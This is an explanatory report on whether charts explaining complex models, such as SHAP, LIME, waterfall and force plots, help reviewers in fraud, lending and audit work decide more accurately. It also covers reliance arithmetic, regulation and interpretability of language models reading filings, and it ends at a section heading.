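# Whether visual explanations of complex models improve trust or accuracy in financial analysis

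## Reviewers, models and the meaning of trust and accuracy

Banks, card issuers, investors and auditors use statistical models to score large numbers of cases on how likely a payment is to be fraudulent, how likely a borrower is to default or how unusual a ledger entry looks. Often a person, here called the reviewer, sees the score before anyone acts on it and can override it. Many of the models are too complicated for anyone to follow from input to output, so firms put a chart beside the score to show which inputs raised or lowered it, and by how much. A visual explanation is a chart of this kind, or a highlighted display that serves the same purpose.

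Firms hope that visual explanations will increase reviewers' trust in the model and improve their decisions. One can happen without the other, though people often conflate them. For example, a reviewer who has grown more confident in a model may also have stopped catching its mistakes.

### Three jobs

In card fraud work, a model scores every payment as it arrives. Typically, payments with low scores go through, those with very high scores are blocked automatically, and the rest go to an analyst, who checks the amount, merchant, device and cardholder's recent spending before approving or declining them. The analyst therefore sees a skewed sample. A model that is right about nearly every payment overall can be right about far fewer in the middle band, where its scores are least decisive. Time is short in this kind of work. Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025), in *Trade-offs in Financial AI*,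 interviewed 20 finance professionals, one of whom said that financial-crime investigators had targets of one to three days for clearing a case.

A loan officer usually has a fuller file. The model estimates the probability of default from income, debts and repayment history, and the officer approves, refuses or changes the terms. A bad loan eventually shows up in the bank's accounts, but a wrongful refusal is very hard to detect because the bank never learns how that applicant would have repaid.

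Auditors check other people's figures. They may judge an accounting estimate, such as the sum a bank sets aside for expected loan losses, against a figure that a model produces. They may also review ledger entries that a model has flagged as unusual and decide which need investigating. Auditing standards govern how much evidence is enough. The right answer may emerge years later, or never, so experiments on all three jobs tend to use old cases with known outcomes or cases that the researchers constructed.

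### Why the models are hard to read

A single decision tree is easy for a loan officer to follow. It is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the checking account is nearly empty, whether the loan runs longer than two years, and whether the applicant is under 25. Each answer leads to another test, until the case reaches an end point (a leaf) that gives a prediction.

Modellers combine trees into an ensemble because many trees together tend to predict better than one. A random forest trains each tree on a different random sample of past cases, then takes the average or the majority of the trees' predictions. Gradient boosting builds trees in sequence, fitting each one to the errors left by the earlier ones.

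A forest of 500 trees, each ten tests deep, has up to 512,000 leaves, and one loan application passes through as many as 5,000 tests. Age may appear in hundreds of the forest's tests at different cut-offs, and its effect in each depends on the answers higher up the tree. Youth might count heavily against an applicant with a long loan and hardly at all against one with savings. Anyone with access can inspect every step, but no single number in the model is "the effect of age". A traditional scorecard has such a number because each input adds or subtracts a fixed number of points.

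In *Explainable AI for EU AI Act compliance audits*, Damen, Wiersma and colleagues, consultants at Protiviti, trained a random forest on a published set of loan records, with inputs such as age, housing, savings and loan duration. They kept back 200 loans for testing, and the forest classified 148 of them (74%) correctly. Of the 52 errors, 38 were good loans marked as bad and 14 were bad loans marked as good. To explain single predictions they used SHAP, which divides a prediction among its inputs, and LIME, which fits a simple model around one case. For one application the forest put the probability of a bad loan at 82%, and the LIME chart showed a low checking-account balance and a low age as the main drivers. A loan officer looking at that chart still has to work out whether the forest classified the application correctly.

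### Trust, reliance and accuracy

Stated trust is the confidence people report in a model, usually on a rating scale. Reliance is how often the reviewer's decision follows the model's prediction. Neither measure accounts for whether the prediction was right. Each case has four possible outcomes, because the prediction can be right or wrong and the reviewer can follow it or not.

| | Reviewer follows the model | Reviewer overrides the model |
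|---|---|---|
| Model is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| Model is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance (a detected error) |

Appropriate reliance means both accepting good predictions and rejecting bad ones. Overreliance is following the model when it is wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the usual definition, accepting incorrect output, and adds delegating a decision to a system when that is inappropriate. Error detection is the share of the model's wrong predictions that the reviewer overrides. Accuracy is the share of all final decisions that are correct.

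Ratings of trust are a poor substitute for the behavioural measures. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and explained that the ratings mislead because people can trust a system highly when it agrees with them, without weighing its advice, or distrust a system but have to rely on it anyway. Accuracy, which 16 of the 22 experiments reported, can also mislead, because a reviewer who accepts everything from a very good model will score well without exercising any judgement.

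Agreement can also be a coincidence. A loan officer who had already decided to refuse an application, and then sees the model predict default, agrees with the model without having relied on it. Largely for this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments had people decide first, then see the model's advice, then decide again. Researchers can then count how often people switched from a wrong answer to the model's correct one, and how often they kept a correct answer when the model was wrong. The two-step design is somewhat unrealistic for fraud work, where the analyst knows from the start that the model's score put the payment in the queue. A larger worry for finance is that 20 of the 22 experiments used novices.

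### The score-only condition

Suppose analysts working alone classify 70% of a set of payments correctly, and analysts who see a model's score and a chart explaining it classify 80% correctly. The chart may have contributed nothing to the ten-point gain. A good model's score improves decisions even without an explanation, so analysts who saw only the score might also have reached 80%.

A fair test of the chart therefore compares people who see it with a score-only group, which sees the same predictions on the same cases without an explanation. Comparing the chart group with unaided people instead tests whether the model and chart together are worth having.

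The choice of comparison group can change a study's conclusion. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies, which found no significant difference in decision performance between people who had a model's help with explanations and people who had it without them. An average over many tasks can hide displays that help and others that harm, so this result doesn't show whether explanations help on a particular fraud or lending screen. It is still a reason to compare people who see an explanation with people who see only the model's score before crediting the explanation with a gain.

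### What moves accuracy

For a yes-or-no decision, three quantities fix the reviewer's accuracy. Let *p* be the share of the model's predictions that are right, *a* the share of right predictions that the reviewer accepts, and *o* the share of wrong predictions that the reviewer overrides. Then:

accuracy = *p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·*o*

The first term counts the correct predictions that the reviewer accepts. The second counts the wrong ones that the reviewer fixes, so *o* measures error detection. An explanation can change *a* and *o* but not *p*, which depends on the model and on which cases come up for review.

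In an invented example, reviewers who see only the score accept 90% of right predictions and override 40% of wrong ones (*a* = 0.90, *o* = 0.40). With a chart, they accept 96% and override 20% (*a* = 0.96, *o* = 0.20). If the model is right 85% of the time, accuracy with only the score is 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 82.5%. The table gives the other results and reliance, the share of all predictions that reviewers follow.

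| Model right (*p*) | Condition | Reliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | Score only | 85.5% | 82.5% |
| 85% | Score and chart | 93.6% | 84.6% |
| 70% | Score only | 81.0% | 75.0% |
| 70% | Score and chart | 91.2% | 73.2% |

The same chart, with the same effect on behaviour, raises accuracy in one setting and lowers it in the other. If *p* is the model's accuracy, the chart adds 0.06 × *p* to reviewers' accuracy through the model's correct predictions and subtracts 0.20 × (1 − *p*) through its wrong ones. The two amounts are equal when *p* is 0.20 / 0.26, or about 0.77. The loan model that Damen and colleagues built is just below that point, at 74%, so an effect of this size would lower its reviewers' accuracy from 77.0% to 76.2%. Reliance rises in every case, and stated trust could easily rise too.

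In the example, at *p* = 0.85, the reviewers with the chart reach 84.6% accuracy, which is better than the score-only group but slightly worse than the model alone. Review improves on the model only when people correct more errors than they introduce. At *p* = 0.70 both groups improve on the model, and the score-only group does so by more.

The relevant *p* is the one for the cases under review. In the fraud analyst's queue, it may be well below the model's overall accuracy, and a fall in error detection does the most harm there. In an experiment, researchers set *p* when they pick the cases, and they may include extra errors to have enough to study. Their accuracy figure then applies to that mix of cases. If they report *a* and *o* separately, a bank can substitute its own *p*, though people may behave differently once they notice how often a model fails. The formula also counts all mistakes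 equally, although a missed fraud and a declined grocery payment cost very different sums.

Real results can show a milder form of this pattern. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested explanations in words, not charts. Adding them raised appropriate reliance across all cases by 2.1 percentage points when the advice came as one combined recommendation and by 3.8 points when it came in separate parts. Participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance, so the improvement came from *a*. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice, because their effect on following the advice did not differ measurably between the two. The 37.7% estimate is also uncertain enough that explanations may have modestly reduced error detection.

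### Why firms provide explanations

Many firms would need explanations even if they did not improve accuracy. Most of the professionals Evite and colleagues interviewed, a group weighted towards Europe, saw compliance as a precondition. A consultant who certifies AI systems said that a system without explainability would not get approval, and another participant said that explainability was for "the regulator mostly".

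In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant reasons. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, explains that the lender must either state specific reasons in the notice of refusal or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them within 60 days. If the applicant asks, the lender has 30 days to answer. A list of feature contributions can help a lender write these reasons, but the lender cannot always copy it directly. According to official commentary quoted in a 2023 circular from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), disclosing the key factors behind a poor credit score does not satisfy the duty to give specific reasons for the refusal. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records that the bureau withdrew an earlier circular, on credit decisions based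 on complex algorithms, on 12 May 2025, but the withdrawal did not change the lender's duty.

The American notice goes to the applicant, while the European Union's AI Act also deals with the reviewer, through its rules for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page counts a score that supports decisions on consumer credit or mortgages as high-risk, but not systems that only monitor a bank's exposures after lending or only decide on margin credit for trading. Leaseurope, a leasing industry body, notes that the Act also exempts systems for detecting financial fraud from the credit-scoring category. A model that flags entries in a company's ledger does not assess anyone's creditworthiness, so of the three jobs above, only the loan decision falls in this category, and only when the borrower is an individual.

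Three articles bear on explanations:

- Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for the firm using it to interpret the output and use it appropriately.
- The European Commission's *Article 14* covers human oversight. Reviewers must be able to interpret the output correctly, to override it, and to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the Act calls automation bias.
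- The European Commission's *Article 86* gives a person whom a decision significantly and adversely affects a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

Lenders do not yet have to meet these duties, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union adopted an amendment that moved the high-risk rules for credit scoring to 2 December 2027. A private lender's system already in use by then will be covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The amendment does not name Article 86, but it delays that article's effect too. In a presentation on the draft, which appears in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the Commission explained that the right has no practical effect while no system yet counts as high-risk, and the adopted text also postpones that classification.

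Neither the American duty nor these European articles require evidence that reviewers decide better with an explanation than without one. Article 13 requires the provider to state the system's tested level of accuracy, which corresponds to *p*. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively" and lists what they must be able to do. It does not require anyone to measure how many right predictions reviewers accept or how many wrong ones they catch. Damen and colleagues, drawing on earlier legal scholarship, similarly object that the Act provides for human involvement without defining how to ensure that the oversight is effective or competent.

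## How a prediction is divided among its inputs

The numbers in a visual explanation come from a separate calculation, run after the model has made its prediction. Different methods can divide the same prediction differently, and a single method can give different results when someone changes its settings or runs it again. The two best-known methods are SHAP and LIME, and Damen and colleagues applied both to their random forest model of loan records.

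### SHAP

SHAP uses a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 for sharing a group's winnings among players who contribute different amounts. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats a model's inputs as the players and its prediction as the winnings.

In a hypothetical credit model, predictions depend on two inputs, the applicant's debt ratio and missed payments. The model predicts a 10% risk of default for the baseline applicant, who has a low debt ratio and no missed payments.

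| Applicant | Predicted default risk |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 10% |
| High debt ratio only | 25% |
| Missed payment only | 20% |
| Both | 50% |

The applicant with both a high debt ratio and a missed payment is 40 points above the baseline. The debt ratio alone adds 15 points and the missed payment alone adds 10. The remaining 15 points appear only when the two occur together, so any way of dividing them between the two inputs is a convention.

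Shapley's rule adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the prediction. If the debt ratio goes in first, it adds 15 points (from 10% to 25%), and the missed payment then adds 25 (from 25% to 50%). In the opposite order, the missed payment adds 10 points and the debt ratio adds 30. The debt ratio's contribution is therefore (15 + 30) / 2 = 22.5 points and the missed payment's is (25 + 10) / 2 = 17.5, which together make up the 40-point rise. The rule in effect splits the 15 shared points equally between the two inputs.

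For any number of inputs, the contribution of input *i* is:

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

*n* is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every group *S* that leaves out *i*, including the empty group. |*S*| is the number of inputs in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the prediction when only those inputs are known. The last bracket is how much adding *i* to *S* changes the prediction. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. With two inputs, the fraction is always one half, which gives the averages above.

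Lundberg and Lee required such a division to have three properties. The baseline and the contributions must add up to the prediction, and an absent input must get nothing. If the model changes so that an input matters at least as much as before in every combination of inputs, its contribution must not fall. They showed that among explanations that add contributions together, only the Shapley division has all three properties. Their proof assumes the values of *v*(*S*) are already set, though, and much of the trouble with SHAP comes from choosing them.

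Computing Shapley values is also slow because the number of groups of inputs doubles with every input added. A fraud model with 24 inputs has about 16.8 million groups. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) lists several shortcuts for particular kinds of model, such as linear models and tree ensembles. Software that has to work on any model usually estimates the contributions from a random sample of groups.

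The estimates can vary a good deal between runs. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) gives the example of a loan refusal for which repeated runs produced substantially different explanations, although the model was highly confident and its prediction stayed the same. The contributions can still add up exactly in every run. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), 3,240 SHAP explanations matched their predictions almost to the limit of the computer's precision, but the method forces them to match, so this doesn't show whether the explanations are stable.

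### Correlated inputs

Most models cannot run with an input missing, so calculating *v*(*S*) requires a substitute for each missing value. Lundberg and Lee define *v*(*S*) as the model's average prediction over cases that share the known values. If only the applicant's age is known, and it is 22, the average is taken over other 22-year-olds and so reflects the short credit histories that people of that age have.

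Such averages are hard to estimate. A common shortcut is to draw the absent values from the whole data set, as if the inputs were unrelated. The model may then have to score a 22-year-old with 30 years of credit history, and that score is included in the average even though nothing in the training data resembles such an applicant.

The two approaches can disagree even about a very simple model. Suppose a model uses only the debt ratio, but the file also lists monthly interest payments, which rise and fall exactly in step with it. The model predicts a 30% risk for one applicant, against an average of 10%. The shortcut gives all 20 percentage points to the debt ratio and none to the interest payments, which accurately reflects the model's formula. Lundberg and Lee's definition gives 10 points to each, because knowing either one is enough to work out the prediction. A compliance officer checking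 whether a model uses a forbidden input could therefore reach opposite conclusions from two charts both labeled SHAP.

Correlated inputs also make models harder to compare. Two models can be about equally accurate even if one relies more on the debt ratio and the other on interest payments. This may partly explain a result in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025), which compared SHAP rankings across different models of credit-card default in Taiwan. The strongest and weakest predictors tended to keep similar ranks across models, while the ranks of other inputs varied a lot. The paper advises extra scrutiny before a lender gives customers or regulators a reason based on an input with an unstable rank.

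### Choice of baseline

If the baseline in the loan example is instead an applicant with a high debt ratio, the starting point is 25%, and the prediction for the applicant under review is still 50%. The debt ratio now contributes nothing, because the two applicants do not differ on it, and the missed payment contributes 25 points.

Both divisions are correct. One shows why this applicant is riskier than someone with neither problem, and the other shows why the applicant is riskier than someone with the same debt ratio. A loan officer who sees a zero beside "debt ratio" without knowing the baseline could easily conclude that the debt is harmless, even though removing it would cut the predicted risk from 50% to 20%.

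Fraud detection has no obvious baseline. Psychoula, Gutmann and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection*, trained eight models on a public set of card transactions, 3.49% of them fraudulent. They then used SHAP to explain one transaction twice, first with only normal transactions as the baseline and then with only fraudulent ones. The explanations changed more for the random forest, the gradient-boosted trees and the neural network than for simpler models such as logistic regression.

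Suppose a model scores a payment at 60%. When the payment is compared with normal payments averaging 3%, its contributions sum to +57 points, and most bars in the chart point towards fraud. When it is compared with known frauds averaging 85%, they sum to −25 points, and most bars point away from fraud. Psychoula and colleagues recommend a reference point that makes sense to the analyst, and mention blacklisted accounts as a possible choice.

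A larger reference set generally makes the explanation more reliable but slower to compute. For the gradient-boosted trees, one explanation took 120 seconds with 600 reference transactions and 242 seconds with 4,000, while LIME took about five seconds. Four minutes per chart is too slow for an analyst with a queue of payments, but the shortcuts for tree ensembles are much faster than the general-purpose version of SHAP.

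### LIME

LIME relies on the idea that a complicated model may behave almost like a straight line close to any one case. As Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set it out, the software goes through four steps:

1. It makes thousands of altered copies of the case, for example the same loan application with a different income or without the missed payment.
2. It runs the model on every copy and records the predictions.
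3. It gives each copy a weight, which is higher the more closely the copy resembles the original.
4. It fits a linear model to the weighted predictions, keeping only a few inputs, and reports the coefficients as contributions.

The fit minimises Σ π(*z*) × [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]², where *z* is a copy, *f* is the model being explained, *g* is the linear model and π(*z*) is the copy's weight. Ribeiro and colleagues set the weight to exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is the copy's distance from the original input and σ controls how quickly the weight falls as *D* grows.

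The loan example has only four combinations, so LIME can use all of them as its copies. The real applicant, who has both problems, gets a weight of 1, the two copies with one problem removed get 0.5 each, and the copy with neither gets 0.25. With these weights, the best fit gives the debt ratio 25 points and the missed payment 20, compared with 22.5 and 17.5 from SHAP. LIME's contributions total 45 points, although the actual rise is 40, and its linear model predicts 48.3% for this applicant instead of 50%. If the weights fall off more steeply, the contributions approach 30 and 25, which are the effects of removing each problem while leaving the other in place.

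All of these answers are arithmetically correct. They differ because they average the effect of debt over different comparisons, and no fact about the applicant determines which average is right. Ribeiro and colleagues chose their weighting by judgement, and Lundberg and Lee showed that the same regression produces SHAP values with a different weighting.

LIME's linear model can also fit poorly. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, LIME reproduced a median of 54.5% of the variation in the complex model's predictions near the case being explained, and less than half for a fifth of the explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues had warned that there may be no faithful linear explanation where a model is highly non-linear even close to the case. They suggested showing users an estimate of the fit, which a bar chart of contributions alone does not provide.

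LIME's answers can change between runs because a real application has too many possible copies to use them all, so each run draws a new random sample. *OptiLIME* (2020) identifies this sampling as the major source of instability. *S-LIME* (2021) demonstrates the instability on breast cancer data, where even the top three inputs changed order when LIME explained the same case again. Limiting the list to a few inputs makes the instability worse, since a slightly different sample can replace one input on the list with another.

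A larger sample helps, but it is hard to know in advance how large it needs to be. A firm can also fix the software's random seed so that it draws the same sample and produces the same chart every time, but the chart still depends on one arbitrary draw.

A better precaution is to repeat the calculation and measure how much the answers differ. Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) proposed two indices for this in *Statistical stability indices for LIME* and tried them on credit-risk data. Stability also depends on the underlying model. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) scored the stability of LIME explanations on a German credit data set at 0.79 for a random forest and 0.64 for LightGBM, a gradient-boosting program (higher is more stable). LIME's scores were lower than SHAP's throughout.

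### Profiles, counterfactuals and anchors

SHAP and LIME both produce a list of contributions, which is not always what the reviewer needs. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) describes several alternatives. The table applies three of them to the applicant at 50%, assuming the bank refuses anyone above 30%.

| Method | Reviewer's question | Result for this applicant |
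|---|---|---|
| Ceteris-paribus profile | How does the prediction move if one input changes and the others stay fixed? | As the debt ratio falls from high to low, the risk goes from 50% to 20% |
| Counterfactual | What would have to be different for the decision to change? | Without the missed payment the risk is 25%, and the bank lends |
| Anchor | Which facts are enough to settle the decision? | If the debt ratio is high and there is a missed payment, refuse |

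A ceteris-paribus ("other things equal") profile is a curve that plots the prediction against the value of one input, with the others held fixed. It avoids dividing the 15 joint points between inputs, but it applies only to the applicant in question. For someone with no missed payment, the same change in debt lowers the risk from 25% to 10%. Like the SHAP shortcut, the curve also includes unrealistic cases when inputs are correlated.

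Counterfactuals are useful to a refused applicant, or to a loan officer looking for terms that the bank could accept. A decision often has more than one counterfactual. In this example, a lower debt ratio would also reverse the decision, and it is more useful to know because nobody can undo a missed payment. If the software displays only one counterfactual, the reader can't choose between them.

An anchor is an if-then rule under which the decision almost always stays the same, whatever happens to the other inputs. It usually comes with a precision figure. At 95% precision, 95 of every 100 altered cases that satisfy the rule get the same decision. In this example, a high debt ratio alone is not an anchor, because an applicant with only that problem is at 25% and gets the loan. An anchor does not show how close the case was to the cut-off, which a reviewer deciding whether to override the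 model would probably want to know.

### The Heston study

An explanation is faithful if it matches how the model behaves. Researchers can rarely check this in lending because nobody has an independent record of what the model learned. In *Interpretability in deep learning for finance*, Brigo, Huang and colleagues (2021) studied option pricing instead, where they could generate data from equations that specialists understand well.

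The Heston model describes a share price whose volatility also varies at random. Its five parameters include the long-run level of volatility and the speed at which volatility returns to that level. Given the parameters, a trader can calculate option prices. Calibration is the reverse, finding the parameters that fit a set of prices. The researchers generated synthetic data from the model and trained neural networks to do the calibration. The inputs were volatilities implied by option prices, arranged in an 8-by-11 grid for one type of network.

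Brigo and colleagues compared Shapley values with explanations of the networks from LIME and two methods designed for neural networks, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass contributions backwards through the layers. The publisher's summary of the journal version, KeAi's *Interpretability in deep learning for finance* (2026), quotes Brigo as saying that the local methods "often produced unstable or financially unintuitive explanations". Shapley values consistently picked out option maturities and strike prices in ways that fitted the Heston model's known behaviour.

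This is good evidence against relying on a single LIME chart, but weaker evidence that a single SHAP chart is safe. The study treats Shapley values as a global method, one that summarises a model's behaviour across many predictions. Lundberg and Lee designed SHAP to explain one prediction at a time, which is how loan officers and fraud analysts use it. Summarising many cases smooths out errors that remain in each individual explanation.

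The equations fix the relationship between parameters and prices, so the researchers could tell which inputs ought to matter, but not what a particular network had learned. If an explanation looked odd, either the explanation or the network could be at fault. Fully connected networks, in which every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next, were more accurate than convolutional ones, which scan the grid in small patches. The explanations for the fully connected networks were also easier to interpret.

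### What moved the model and what is true

Even an explanation that is faithful, stable and measured from a sensible baseline describes only the model, while the reviewer has to decide about a borrower or a firm. The missed payment added 17.5 points because past borrowers with missed payments defaulted more often. This applicant may have missed the payment because the bank closed the wrong account. A phone call could establish that, but the reason for the missed payment is not among the model's inputs, so no method for dividing up the prediction can reveal it.

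SHAP can divide wrong predictions among their inputs as well as right ones. For every loan that Damen and colleagues' forest misclassified, it can produce a list of contributions that adds up exactly.

A contribution describes an input's effect on the model's prediction, not its causal effect on the borrower. If a model links frequent changes of address with default, moving less often may not improve an applicant's ability to repay. The counterfactual "with fewer address changes, the bank would have lent" is true of the model but could still be poor financial advice.

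Explanations can expose a bad model when the reader knows enough to recognise a bad reason. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It was 94% accurate on posts held back for testing, but LIME showed that it depended on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism group. Anyone can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion, but a fraud analyst who sees a large contribution from the type of phone has a harder job, because the phone might be a real sign of fraud or might only have coincided with fraud in the months the training data covers.

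### Language models that read filings

A credit model has a fixed list of named inputs, while a language model that processes an annual report takes in tens of thousands of words whose meanings depend on one another. Explanations for language models may point to source passages, highlight influential words or list concepts active inside the model.

Tatsat and Shater (2025) tried several such techniques on financial text in *Beyond the Black Box*. Both work in quantitative analytics at Barclays. Risk.net published its version of the paper, *Beyond the black box*, in September 2026.

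In one experiment, researchers asked two systems about the deadlines for Form 8-K, on which American companies report major events. Google's small Gemma-2B model, without help, gave the usual four business days and no source. The second system, which searched a database of filings and financial documents before answering, added exceptions and cited a Securities and Exchange Commission rule by number.

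A citation lets the reviewer check the answer against something outside the model, unlike a list of contributions. Even so, the source may not support every sentence, and the model may have drawn on its training instead. In this case the citation was to a whole rule, so a reviewer would have to search the rule to confirm that one kind of disclosure is due on the same day. A highlighted passage would shorten that search, but it would not alert the reviewer to a footnote elsewhere in the filing that the system had failed to retrieve.

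Tatsat and Shater's system searched only when finance-related concepts made up less than 20% of the model's internal activity, a threshold they chose for illustration. They meant this to catch answers the model might be inventing. But the measure only tracks whether a text is about finance, so it could miss a false statement about filing deadlines.

Word highlights apply the same logic as LIME and SHAP. The software removes words, runs the model again and colours each word by how far the output moved. In the sentence "The company no longer expects to breach its loan covenants," removing "no longer" turns good news into bad, so those words get a strong positive colour, while "breach" may get a strong negative one. The meaning depends on the combination, as it did with the 15 shared points in the loan example, and a reviewer skimming for red words could take the sentence as a warning. Removing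 words also produces broken sentences unlike most of the model's training data. Highlights of this kind show that the output was sensitive to certain words, but not that the model interpreted the sentence correctly.

Other techniques examine a model's internal activity. Tatsat and Shater gave GPT-2, a small model from 2019, pairs of financial prompts, one sound and one corrupted. They copied pieces of internal activity from the sound run into the corrupted one and measured how far this restored the right answer. Certain components in layers 8 and 10 had the most influence. Because the researchers intervened, this is causal evidence about the model. A developer could use it, but a credit analyst could do very little with it.

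Researchers try to put such findings into words using internal features. At each word, a language model's internal state is a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, each of which helps represent many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that converts this list into a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero. Training minimises ‖*x* − *x*′‖² + α‖*h*‖₁, where *x* is the original list, *h* is the longer one and *x*′ is the reconstruction of *x* from *h*. The first term penalises lost information. The second penalises activity in the longer list, and α sets the strength of that penalty. Ideally, each entry in *h*, called a feature, stands for one concept. Another language model often labels the feature after reading the texts that activate it most strongly, so the label is an informed guess.

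Tatsat and Shater used features of this kind to flag biased wording in loan files and reported results for five short texts. The system flagged the three that tied risk to being a woman or a single mother, which scored between 36% and 41% for bias-related features. The other two were unobjectionable and scored 25% and 28%. The sentence that scored 25% was about income and debt ratios, which suggests that the measure picks up a good deal besides bias. Five texts are too few to give an error rate.

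They also artificially strengthened a credit-risk feature while Gemma-2B rated the sentiment of financial statements. The number of "very positive" statements the model classified correctly rose from 654 to 953. This shows that the feature can influence the rating, but not that it caused any particular rating before they intervened.

In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2025) come closer to dividing up a single prediction. They sorted 7,278 features of the larger Gemma-2-9B into 46 economic topics and used the model to predict from news articles whether quantities such as employment would rise or fall. They calculated each feature's contribution by multiplying its activation by the forecast's sensitivity to that activation, then adding up the results over the words of the article.

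This is an approximation that works best for small changes. If the loan example follows the formula 10 + 15*d* + 10*m* + 15*dm*, where *d* is 1 when the applicant has a high debt ratio and *m* is 1 when the applicant has a missed payment, the same calculation gives debt 30 points and the missed payment 25. These add up to 55 points, but the prediction rises by only 40.

Chen and colleagues compared these contributions with the model's own account of which topics mattered. The two partly agreed, but for four of the forecasts, including Treasury bill and corporate bond rates, the correlation was not statistically significant. A mismatch is a reason not to accept a written justification as a record of how the model reached its answer, but it does not prove the model's account wrong, because the internal measure is approximate.

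The Treasury bill forecast shows how poor such a justification can be. The researchers described a housing crisis and asked how the three-month rate would change. The model predicted a rise, on the grounds that nervous investors would rush to buy bills. Heavy buying pushes prices up and rates down, so the reason contradicts the forecast. When the researchers strengthened a feature linked to quantitative easing (large-scale bond buying by central banks), the model predicted a fall, and its explanation included central banks cutting rates in a crisis. The researchers knew from the 2008 crisis which forecast was wrong and which way to adjust it, whereas an analyst with a new filing does not yet know the outcome. A firm that rents a language model over the internet also usually cannot inspect or adjust its features.

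Features can also be the inputs to a simpler model that a person can read directly. Chen and colleagues predicted share returns from their labelled features and got a Sharpe ratio (a measure of return relative to risk) of 5.22, against 3.67 with the model's raw internal numbers. Tatsat and Shater fed features from news headlines into a small decision tree that predicted whether a share price would rise or fall. A reviewer can follow every branch of that tree but still has to judge whether its tests make sense. For example, one of the features it relied on was "names of places or locations".

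## How charts show a model's reasons, and how well people read them

After software calculates how much each input contributed to a prediction, someone has to choose how to chart those contributions. Charts of the same contributions can look very different, and readers may miss a fact in one that is obvious in another.

### One loan in four charts

Suppose a model predicts a 40% risk of default for an applicant, against a baseline of 20%. Five inputs account for the 20-point difference.

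| Input | Contribution (points) | Position of the bar in a waterfall plot |
|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | +18 | from 22% to 40% |
| Missed payment | +12 | from 10% to 22% |
| Savings | −9 | from 19% to 10% |
| Years in current job | −4 | from 23% to 19% |
| Length of loan | +3 | from 20% to 23% |

A bar chart gives each input a bar that starts from a common zero line. Inputs that raise the predicted risk have bars running to the right, and inputs that lower it have bars running to the left, usually with the longest at the top. The common starting line makes it easy to see that the debt ratio matters most, and twice as much as savings. A plain bar chart doesn't show the baseline or the prediction, so a loan officer who wants to know how these bars lead to 40% has to find the baseline elsewhere and add the bars to it.

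A waterfall plot shows a running total by starting each bar where the previous one ended. According to SHAP's documentation page, *waterfall plot*, the chart starts at the bottom with the model's expected output, the baseline. Each row then adds a red bar for an increase or a blue bar for a decrease, and the top bar ends at the prediction. The last column of the table gives the running totals, from the bottom row up.

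The bars in a waterfall plot don't share a starting line, so their lengths are harder to compare. The running total can also mislead, because it depends on the order in which the bars are drawn. Here it falls to 10% after the third bar, but it would climb to 50% after the second if the software drew the largest contributions first. Neither figure is a prediction the model made. When there are many inputs, SHAP shows ten rows by default and groups the smallest contributions in the bottom one. A bottom row close to zero may therefore hide several effects that cancel out.

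A force plot shows the contributions in one horizontal strip, with the red segments end to end on the left and the blue ones on the right, meeting at the prediction. For this applicant, the red segments total 33 points, from 7% to 40%, and the blue ones total 13 points, from 40% to 53%. The strip takes up little room on a screen and makes the balance between the two sides easy to see. But its outer ends, 7% and 53%, have no useful meaning, and the baseline falls inside the red block. Segments for small contributions, such as the length of the loan, have hardly any space for a label.

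A coloured table shows the facts of the application along with how much each one contributed. Each row is an applicant and each column is an input, and the software shades each cell red or blue, more strongly for larger contributions. This applicant's debt ratio would be deep red, savings a medium blue and the length of the loan barely tinted. When the officer looks down a column, they may notice that the same debt ratio is deep red for one person and pale for another, because the rest of their details differ. However, few people could tell from colour alone that one cell stands for 18 points and another for 12.

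### Many cases at once

A beeswarm plot summarises hundreds or thousands of cases. Each input has a row, and each case is a dot on that row, placed further right the more the input raised the prediction. Dots pile up where many cases have similar contributions. The input with the largest average effect comes first, and a dot's colour shows the input's value, from blue for low to red for high (Cunha, 2025, *Producing and Evaluating Visual Representations Toward Effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence*).

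In a lending model, the red dots would probably be on the right in the row for debt and on the left in the row for savings, because large savings lower the predicted risk. Red means "high value" in a beeswarm plot but "raises the prediction" in a waterfall plot from the same software. A developer can use a beeswarm plot to check that inputs push predictions in sensible directions. The plot is much less useful to a loan officer, who cannot pick out one applicant among the dots.

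### Bar charts, waterfall plots and force plots compared

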